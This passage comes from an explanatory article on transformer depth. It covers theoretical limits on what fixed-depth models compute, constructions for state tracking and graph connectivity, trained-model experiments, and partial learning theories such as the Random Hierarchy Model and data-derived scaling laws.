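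They also argue that much shallower transformers would fail. They compare a transformer with a group of computers that each hold a small part of the input, work on it locally and then exchange messages in rounds. A transformer can carry out an $R$-round procedure in $R + 1$ layers, and the computers can simulate $L$ layers in a number of rounds proportional to $L$. Theorists conjecture that these computers need a number of rounds proportional to $\log N$ to tell one ring of $N$ nodes from two rings of $N/2$. If that is right, a transformer of limited size also needs logarithmic depth to do so.

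The argument assumes numbers with about $\log n$ bits and a width that grows more slowly than the length of the text. It also assumes the MLPs can compute any function of a single token's vector. This makes the transformer more powerful than a real one, so the lower limit on depth is more convincing.

Pointer doubling does not make multi-hop questions about stored facts easy, because it needs a token for each link, where the model can update the pointer. John Lennon's marriage to Yoko Ono is stored in the model's weights and has no token of its own in "The spouse of the performer of *Imagine* is". To get from the song to Ono in one step, the model would also have to store the combined fact that the performer of *Imagine* married Ono. So a model could be good at following eight links in its prompt and still be unable to chain four facts from memory.

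### How far 32 or 80 layers can reach

Merrill and Sabharwal extended the doubling idea to the first two of the three hard tasks. For state tracking, each word of the text describes a change from any old state to a new one. Two neighbouring changes combine into one, two such pairs combine into a change that covers four words, and so on. This works for every *regular language*, a set of strings that a machine with a fixed number of states can recognise by reading from left to right. For $n$ tokens, their construction needs $4\lceil \log_2 n \rceil + 5$ layers.

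Connections between places are harder, because a place can have many outgoing links and one pointer is not enough. Their construction keeps a yes-or-no entry for every pair of places. Let $B_\ell(i,j)$ mean that a path of at most $2^\ell$ links leads from $i$ to $j$. Then

$$B_{\ell+1}(i,j) \iff \text{there is a } k \text{ with } B_\ell(i,k) \text{ and } B_\ell(k,j)$$

Each round takes two layers, and there are 18 others, so $n$ places need $2\lceil \log_2 n \rceil + 18$ layers. The two formulas give these guaranteed sizes:

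| Layers | Text length for state tracking | Places in the connection task |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 64 tokens | 128 |
| 80 | 262,144 tokens | 2.1 billion |

(For state tracking, Merrill and Sabharwal give 107 and about 440,000 tokens in their introduction, which are the values without rounding the logarithm up.)

The second column of results is much less useful than it looks. The construction needs $n^3$ blank tokens as working space, which is about 2.1 million for 128 places and about $10^{28}$ for 2.1 billion. Some of its attention heads also have to attend to later tokens, which a next-token model cannot do. The state-tracking result has neither problem, and it covers texts far longer than a sentence. Both constructions make the idealised assumption that each attention head puts all its weight on the best matches.

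### A limit that needs no conjecture

Chen, Peng and Wu (2024), in *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*, proved the first limit on multi-layer next-token transformers that does not depend on an unproved conjecture. Their task is a series of look-ups in $L$ tables. The model looks up the first key in the first table, uses the result together with the second key in the second table, and continues to the last:

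$$i_1 = f_1(w_1), \quad i_2 = f_2(w_2, i_1), \quad \dots, \quad i_L = f_L(w_L, i_{L-1})$$

The text gives the tables in reverse order and the keys only at the end, which prevents pointer doubling. To join the first two tables in advance, a token in the first table would need the second key, which has not appeared yet. Only the tokens at the end can use the keys, so they must do the look-ups one after another. In a BERT-like model, every token can use the keys from the start, so a number of layers proportional to $\log L$ is enough.

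Chen and colleagues treat each layer as one round of messages between parts of the text. They prove that $L$ layers fail whenever

$$H d p \le n^{2^{-4L}}$$

where $H$ is the number of heads, $d$ the size of each head and $p$ the number of bits per number. With $L + 1$ layers, a model whose size grows only as a power of $\log n$ succeeds. One extra layer can therefore make an enormous difference as texts get longer.

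For models of real size, however, the bound rules out nothing. The heads in a layer of the largest GPT-2 have a combined size of 1,600, so with 16-bit numbers the left side is 25,600. For two layers, the exponent on the right is 1/256. The inequality would hold only for texts longer than $25{,}600^{256}$ tokens, a number with more than 1,100 digits. The theorem establishes that the number of layers matters in principle, but it does not determine how many layers a particular model needs.

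### Writing out steps and repeating layers

A model can get around the limit set by its depth by writing out its steps, since each new token starts another pass through the layers. In the example with managers, a model could write "B", then "C", and so on up to "I". It would need eight tokens instead of three rounds, but each token would require only one look-up. Chen and colleagues show that a one-layer model can solve the task that is too hard for $L$ layers if it writes out the $L$ steps.

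Merrill and Sabharwal also cite earlier proofs that a transformer with limited precision can run any polynomial-time algorithm if it is allowed to write enough steps. They show that if the number of steps grows only in proportion to $\log n$, the model stays within TC⁰. The same growth in the number of layers would let it track states and find connections.

The difference arises because a result from the last layer can return to the first layer only through the token the model writes, which is one item from a fixed vocabulary. A deeper stack passes the full vectors of all tokens from each layer to the next.

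*Looped* transformers do this without extra weights, by running the same block of layers several times. For state tracking, Merrill and Sabharwal repeat a block of eight layers $\lceil \log_2 n \rceil$ times and then run nine more. A text of 1,024 tokens takes 89 layers this way, compared with 45 if every layer has its own weights. But one set of weights works for every length, because the model can repeat the block more often for longer texts. This fits the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, whose model began to combine facts it had learned only separately when they ran the same four layers twice.

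Looping the layers a logarithmic number of times is still not enough to draw all the conclusions from a set of if–then rules, unless every polynomial-time problem has a very fast parallel solution, which most theorists doubt.

### What trained models do with more layers

All these theorems are about weights that someone could choose by hand. Merrill and Sabharwal also tested whether training produces such weights, using rearrangements of five items, one of the hardest kinds of state tracking. They trained transformers on 100 million sequences and measured the longest stretch over which each model stayed at least 95% accurate. In one series of models they varied the depth from 6 to 24 layers at a fixed width, and in the other they kept six layers and varied the width from 128 to 1,024.

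Depth $d$ and width $w$ affected the length $n$ very differently:

$$d = 4.8\log_2 n - 15.8, \qquad n = 7.2\log_2 w - 41.7$$

Adding about five layers doubled the length that a model could handle, while doubling the width added only about seven tokens. By the first formula, a 6-layer model can handle about 23 tokens and a 24-layer model about 310. The slope of 4.8 layers per doubling is close to the 4 in the hand-made construction, so training found solutions that use almost as few layers as the theorem allows. Sanford and colleagues likewise report that trained models follow their logarithmic threshold on the k-hop task.

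These conditions are favourable because the models received the correct state as a label after every step, which ordinary text almost never provides. Merrill and Sabharwal also kept only the best of several training runs for each size, so the formulas describe what training can achieve rather than what it usually achieves.

Petty, van Steenkiste and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Depth on Compositional Generalization in Transformer Language Models*, used tasks closer to language. Deeper models usually have more parameters, so any advantage could come from size alone. Petty and colleagues therefore made the MLPs narrower as they added layers, keeping the total at 41, 134 or 374 million parameters. They trained the models on about 131 billion tokens of web text and then on four tasks that require combining familiar parts in new ways.

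In COGS, for example, the model translates sentences such as "A hedgehog ate the cake" into a logical notation that marks who ate what. Some test sentences use a familiar word in a new role, such as "hedgehog" as the object when it appeared only as the subject in training. Others have a new structure, such as clauses nested more deeply than any in training.

Deeper models did better, but most of the improvement came from adding the first few layers. Accuracy levelled off after 4–6 layers on COGS, and after 2–4 layers on a version of COGS with simpler notation and on questions about US geography. These thresholds were about the same for all three model sizes. On the fourth task, turning active sentences into passive ones, the effect of depth was too irregular to give a threshold.

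Deeper models also predict text better, but this does not explain their whole advantage. Petty and colleagues took each deeper model at the point in its training when it predicted text only as well as a shallower one, and it still generalised better after further training on the tasks. So depth helps with combining parts in a way that average prediction quality does not capture.

Prediction itself improved with depth in a similar pattern. The second layer brought a large gain and later layers much smaller ones, which fits the inverse scaling that Liu and colleagues found. The best depth increased with model size, from 5 layers at 41 million parameters to 12 at 134 million and 24 at 374 million. Beyond the best depth, models got worse, apparently because their MLPs had become too narrow. This narrowing may partly explain why the gains levelled off early, and a model that gained layers without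 losing width might keep improving for longer.

The gains on COGS came almost entirely on sentences that use familiar words in new roles. On new structures, even the deep models in the largest class failed systematically. Lack of depth is unlikely to be the reason, because the sentences are short and more layers did not help. The new training on state tracking and the older results on COGS differ most clearly in their training data. For state tracking, every token came with the state that the model had to compute, while the COGS examples were compatible with rules that work only for shallow nesting.

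### Weights that training does not find

A proof that a transformer can do a task specifies weights that do it. Training does not use that specification, so the model can learn a shortcut even if a general method would fit in the same layers. This happened in Bachmann and Nagarajan's graph task, which models could learn once Huang and colleagues changed the training target.

Even if a task lies outside TC⁰, a model can still answer every question of the length that people actually ask. Theorems about depth limit what next-token training could produce. Which of the possible solutions it does produce depends on the data and on how training proceeds, including whether the data have a hierarchical structure that a deep network can learn one level at a time.

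## What theories of learning explain so far and what they leave out

No theory yet derives, from ordinary text and a training algorithm, that a deep transformer will learn to track who sued whom. Researchers have made parts of the problem solvable by simplifying the text, the network or both. The most useful simplification for studying depth replaces language with an artificial grammar whose levels the researchers choose.

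### Learning a grammar one level at a time

*How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (2023) introduced the *Random Hierarchy Model*, a family of artificial languages. Every string starts as one hidden symbol, which a rule replaces with $s$ symbols from the next level down. Further rules replace each of those in the same way, and after $L$ rounds the string has $s^L$ visible tokens. Each level has $v$ possible symbols, and each hidden symbol has $m$ equally likely rules, which work like different ways of saying the same thing. The rules are random, except that no two hidden symbols can produce the same string.

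The original task was to name the top symbol from the visible tokens. The number of examples needed should grow roughly as $m^L$ for a deep network and $m^{s^L}$ for a shallow one. With $m = 8$, $s = 2$ and $L = 3$, these come to 512 and 16.8 million, ignoring constant factors.

Cagnetta and Wyart (2024), in *Towards a theory of how the structure of language is acquired*, extended the model to next-token prediction, with the last token of each string as the target. This token correlates most strongly with tokens that came from the same lowest-level rule, and more weakly with tokens whose common ancestor lies higher in the tree. In a training set of $P$ strings, chance fluctuations hide any correlation weaker than about $1/\sqrt{v^2 P}$. A larger training set therefore reveals relations that go higher up the tree. Level $\ell$ becomes visible at about

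$$P_\ell = \frac{v\, m^{2\ell - 1}}{1 - m/v^{\,s-1}}$$

One of their experiments used $v = 32$, $m = 8$ and $s = 2$, so the denominator is 0.75. Their formulas then give the following values, with a fourth level added to show the trend:

| Levels learned | Earlier tokens used | Possible last tokens, on average | Examples needed | Distinct strings of that length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 8.7 | 340 | 256 |
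| 2 | 3 | 3.1 | 22,000 | 16,000 |
| 3 | 7 | 1.7 | 1.4 million | 67 million |
| 4 | 15 | 1.4 | 89 million | 1.1 × 10¹⁵ |

The last column shows how many examples a model would need if it only counted how often each string occurs, since it would have to see every string at least once. For one or two levels, counting takes no more examples than learning the grammar, but for four levels it takes about 12 million times as many.

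Instead of counting, a learner can group pairs of tokens. Suppose two different pairs come from the same hidden symbol. Once that symbol is fixed, the choice of pair does not affect the last token, so both pairs have the same correlations with the last token. A learner can use this to treat the two pairs as one unit, then group those units in the same way one level up. Each round of grouping uses the result of the previous one, which gives a concrete reason for having several layers.

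Cagnetta and Wyart trained three-layer transformers on this grammar. As the training set grew, the loss fell in steps, at sizes close to those the theory predicted. When they shortened the context, the loss stopped falling at the step the theory predicted.

They also looked inside convolutional networks, which combine neighbouring inputs in fixed local groups. For each string, they chose a hidden symbol and picked a new rule for it, which changed the visible tokens but not the symbol. Once the training set reached about the predicted size, higher layers stopped reacting to this change but still reacted when the symbol itself changed. The theory therefore predicts what layers represent as well as how low the loss gets. This is good support for the step-by-step view, but the test used a language that was built in levels.

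Real sentences have trees of many shapes, some rules are far more common than others, and many phrases are ambiguous. Cagnetta and Wyart also had no proof that gradient descent follows the grouping strategy. *Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining* (2026) addresses this gap for grammars that meet a non-degeneracy condition. It notes that hierarchical functions can be hard to learn, even for deep networks, if the data lack suitable properties.

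The theory also does not explain why transformers do so well. Cagnetta, Favero and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Representation Learning in Simple Hierarchical Languages*, predicted and confirmed that convolutional networks learn these grammars from less data than transformers do. Convolutional networks have local connections that match the tree, and they reuse the same weights at every position, which gives them access to stronger correlations. The paper also cites experiments in which transformers did not consistently learn a hierarchical rule when the training data also fitted a non-hierarchical one.

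### Predicting the loss on real text

Cagnetta and Wyart conjectured that in real language, too, the amount of context a model can use depends on the amount of data. In Shakespeare's plays, split into individual letters, spaces and punctuation marks, correlations faded with distance at a rate that implies a model needs about seven times as much data to double its usable context. Small transformers followed this pattern.

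Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, turned the idea into a prediction of how fast the loss falls. They drop the artificial grammar and measure two properties of the text. Correlations between tokens $n$ places apart shrink as $n^{-\beta}$. The uncertainty about the next token, given the previous $n$, approaches its minimum as $n^{-\gamma}$. With $P$ training tokens, chance fluctuations hide correlations smaller than about $P^{-1/2}$, so the model can learn to use tokens up to a distance $n^*$:

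$$n^* \propto P^{1/(2\beta)}, \qquad \mathcal{L}(P) - \mathcal{L}_0 \propto (n^*)^{-\gamma} = P^{-\gamma/(2\beta)}$$

where $\mathcal{L}_0$ is the loss that no amount of data removes. The last step assumes that the model quickly learns to make good use of everything within that distance.

| Text | $\gamma$ | $\beta$ | Predicted exponent | Effect of ten times the data on the removable loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
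| TinyStories (children's stories) | 0.325 | 0.88 | 0.185 | 35% lower |
| WikiText (Wikipedia articles) | 0.265 | 0.94 | 0.141 | 28% lower |

GPT-2-style and LLaMA-style transformers trained from scratch improved at close to the predicted rates. This is the most impressive quantitative result here because it holds for multi-layer language models trained on real text, and none of the exponents was fitted to the learning curves.

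However, the prediction depends partly on the models. The uncertainty that $\gamma$ describes cannot be measured directly, so Cagnetta and colleagues estimated it from the losses of their best-trained models at different context lengths. Several architectures, including some that are not transformers, gave similar values, so $\gamma$ does seem to be a property of the text. Even with the largest training sets, the models could use only a few tens of tokens of context, or a few sentences. Nobody knows whether the formula holds for trillions of training tokens and contexts the length of a book.

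A rival explanation is that such power laws arise because some patterns in language are common and many are rare. *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* (2025) tested this in theory by making some rules of the artificial grammar much more common than others. This changed the exponent for naming the top symbol, but for next-token prediction, the exponent at large training-set sizes depended only on the hierarchy.

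### How lower loss could bring combinations of skills

Following an argument takes several skills at once, such as applying a rule, comparing dates and resolving a pronoun. If language drew on 1,000 basic skills, there would be about 41 billion combinations of four, far too many to train a model on each one.

In *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, Arora and Goyal (2023) address the emergence of skills without analysing training, which they consider too difficult. They start from the scaling laws, the observed regularities in how loss falls as models and training sets grow, and use a statistical framework to connect the loss to competence at the basic skills behind language tasks. They derive that competence at combinations of $t$ skills emerges at nearly the same scale as competence at single skills. They call this *slingshot generalization* because it appears to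 exceed what standard theories of generalization allow.

A simpler calculation than theirs shows how a model can get better at combining skills by getting better at each one. If it fails at each skill 20% of the time, and the failures are independent, it will manage four skills together 41% of the time. If the failure rate drops to 5%, it will manage all four 81% of the time, even if it has never practised that combination.

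Arora and Goyal's account assumes that the scaling laws hold and that language tasks break down into skills whose failures show up in the loss. A full theory would have to explain both assumptions. Together they imply that the network must have a strong tendency to generalise well, but they do not explain where that tendency comes from. The account also does not identify a mechanism by which layers combine two skills.

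*An Information Theory of Compute-Optimal Size Scaling, Emergence, and Plateaus* (2024) represents skills as points in a random network, with a link between two skills that the model can combine. A model succeeds at a task if paths connect all the skills the task needs. In such networks, a single large cluster appears once there is more than one link per skill on average. If $c$ is the average number of links per skill, the share $g$ of skills in that cluster satisfies

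$$g = 1 - e^{-cg}$$

The share $g$ of skills in the cluster is zero at $c = 1$, 58% at $c = 1.5$ and 94% at $c = 3$. The chance that five randomly chosen skills all belong to the cluster is about $g^5$, which rises from 7% to 74% as $c$ goes from 1.5 to 3. An ability can therefore appear quite suddenly while the number of links grows smoothly. Tasks that mix skills of different levels give a more gradual curve.

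This account predicts that combinations of skills emerge more abruptly than in Arora and Goyal's account. To test it on a real model, researchers would need to identify the model's skills and links independently, because they could fit almost any curve by choosing these afterwards.

### Exact solutions for one attention layer

An and Huang (2026), in *Exact theory of next-token prediction*, simplify the network instead. They solve a model with one attention head and no softmax. The tokens are vectors of $D$ random numbers, and a fixed "teacher" head of the same form produces the correct output for the last of $N$ tokens. A "student" has to find the teacher's $D$ weights from $P$ such sequences. If the outputs contain no noise, the error of the best estimate, relative to knowing nothing, is

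$$\max\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{PN}{D}\right)$$

This is because a sequence of $N$ tokens gives $N$ independent equations for the $D$ unknowns. With $D = 500$, the student needs 100 sequences of 5 tokens or 50 sequences of 10.

If the outputs are noisy and nothing penalises large weights, the error first falls, then rises sharply where $PN = D$, and then falls again. Researchers call this *double descent* and have also observed it in deep networks. Simulations matched An and Huang's formulas closely.

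The model predicts how much data one such head needs. But its tokens are random and unrelated, so there is no grammar or meaning to learn. The student also has exactly the same form as the rule it must learn, whereas nobody knows whether a transformer has the right form for the rules behind human text.

In *Extending a Mathematical Theory of the Emergence of Knowledge from the Experience*, Jones and McClelland (2025) trained a one-layer transformer on data with some meaning: 92 sentences about eight living things, such as "robin can fly". After "robin can", the words "grow", "move" and "fly" are equally correct.

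Jones and McClelland show that the course of learning is predictable from the structure of the sentences. Their model learned in two phases. Given "robin can ___", it at first used only "can" and predicted the words that most often follow it, such as "grow". Later, attention let it use "robin" as well, which narrowed the options. The word just before the gap affects the output through two learned matrices, while the name of the animal or plant does so through four.

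Unlike scaling laws, this theory predicts which distinctions a model learns and when. The similarities between the learned vectors for the eight living things also correlated with those in ten large language models, at 0.73 on average. But the task was so simple that the MLP played no role and the attention weights stayed nearly equal. The experiment therefore shows little about how a model learns where to attend, and nothing about how layers learn to work together.

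### Attention as weighing possible sources

Chedid asks when attention carries out Bayesian inference, the standard method for updating probabilities on new evidence. Suppose exactly one earlier token $j$ is the source of the information that position $i$ needs, and the query $q$ is a noisy copy of that token's key $k_j$. If $\pi_j$ is the probability of source $j$ before the query is taken into account, and $\sigma^2$ is the amount of noise, Bayes' rule gives

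$$P(j \mid q) \propto \pi_j \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert q - k_j\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right) \propto \pi_j \exp\left(\frac{q \cdot k_j}{\sigma^2} - \frac{\lVert k_j\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

The term $\lVert q\rVert^2$ drops out because it is the same for every source. With $\sigma^2 = \sqrt{d}$ and $\pi_j$ proportional to $\exp(\lVert k_j\rVert^2/2\sigma^2)$, the last term cancels too, leaving the usual formula for attention weights. If each value vector is the average information that its source supplies, the head's output minimizes the expected squared error in estimating what the position needs.

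This account is elegant but explains less than it seems to. Suitable prior probabilities exist for any finite set of keys, so the attention weights of an untrained head with random parameters fit the description too. The account is testable for a trained head only if someone specifies in advance what the sources are and what information they carry.

The best average also may not give the best prediction. Suppose two sources are equally likely, with values −1 and 1, and the prediction requires the square of the value. Both squares are 1, but the square of the average is 0. In Chedid's view, the main limitation of the analysis is the gap between what attention can compute and what training makes it compute.

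One of his results bears directly on depth. Each layer computes its output from the previous layer's hidden states, so the hidden states of all tokens together cannot gain information about the next token from one layer to the next. Layers can only move information and rearrange it into a form that the output map can use. A single position can still gain information, as when "cabinet" receives the information that the subject is plural. Building meaning and refining a guess both consist of making information usable, so the result does not determine which of them a trained model does.

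### Why the pieces do not yet make a theory

*Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining* describes most theoretical results as limited to networks with two or three layers, inputs without structure, or both. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, are much more optimistic but identify a similar gap. Theorists rely mainly on two kinds of solvable model:

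- *Deep linear networks* have many layers that learn together, but can compute only linear functions.
- *Kernel methods* can compute complicated functions, but only from features that are fixed before training.

A transformer learns its own features and uses them to compute nonlinear functions. Theorists have solved a few special cases that combine feature learning with nonlinearity, but they have no general model. They also lack a theory of which structures in natural data a network uses.

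Simon and colleagues argue that partial theories are already useful. For example, theory now specifies how the learning rate should change with a network's width, so engineers can tune it on a small model and reuse it on a large one. This makes training cheaper but does not explain what the large model learns.

Even a correct theory of the loss might not identify the mechanism that produces it. In the small networks of Liu and colleagues, for example, the loss had the same inverse scaling with depth whether the layers were averaging or following a smooth path with too little training. Simon and colleagues also mention that each layer of a language model reduces a measure of next-token error by about the same factor. This is consistent with the view that layers refine a guess, but it could also happen if layers build new features that make the next token steadily easier to predict.

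The average loss also does not determine which abilities a model has. Teoh's multi-token models were better at programming than the ordinary model despite slightly higher next-token loss, so even a formula that predicted loss perfectly would have ranked them incorrectly for programming.

The alternative is to work upwards from individual computations, as Lindsey and colleagues did when they traced a model's steps from Dallas to Texas to Austin. But such findings do not transfer reliably from one prompt to the next. Quanta Magazine reports that models sometimes use different procedures for variations of the same task, for no apparent reason. They can also contain many separate groups of components that do the same thing. Even when strong evidence suggests that a model stores a concept in one place, researchers can sometimes change the model's information about that concept by editing a different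 place.

In December 2026, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that a complete account of a model's mechanisms had proved difficult to produce. The team is shifting its focus from fully explaining networks to safety work with nearer-term benefits. This shift does not show that a complete account is impossible, but the team is among the groups with the best tools and access for producing one.

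A complete list of mechanisms would not explain why training produced them. Simon and colleagues note that research on mechanisms has mostly described what networks have learned, and they compare the missing explanation to the role of evolution in biology.

### Whether any special theory is needed

One possible objection is that nothing is left to explain. A transformer is flexible enough to fit almost any pattern, the training text is enormous, and the training algorithm lowers the loss. Human text is full of correct grammar and sensible arguments, so a system that predicts it well will produce them too. A milder version, which Simon and colleagues discuss, is that researchers need a theory of data rather than one of deep learning.

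If the training data alone determined what a network learns, different networks trained on the same data should end up much alike, and to some extent they do. How fast loss falls on TinyStories and WikiText seems to depend mainly on the text. Simon and colleagues also review evidence that different networks learn similar representations, and that language models' representations become more like those of vision models as performance improves. They caution that the apparent similarity depends heavily on how researchers measure it.

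Flexibility, data and low training loss do not guarantee that a network learns the right solution, so the stronger version of the objection fails. In Bachmann and Nagarajan's graph task, the networks fitted the training graphs perfectly without learning to find the route. In the Random Hierarchy Model, deep and shallow networks trained on the same strings can need vastly different numbers of them to learn the task.

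What a network learns must depend on some structure in its data. According to a well-known theorem, no learning method generalises well on completely arbitrary data. The network matters too. Convolutional networks learn some artificial grammars from fewer examples than transformers do, so a theory of data would also have to cover which structures a given network can find and how quickly. For real language, researchers have measured correlations and uncertainty well enough to predict a loss curve, but they have not identified the statistics that would predict when a model learns to tell "The lawyer sued the doctor" from "The doctor sued the lawyer".
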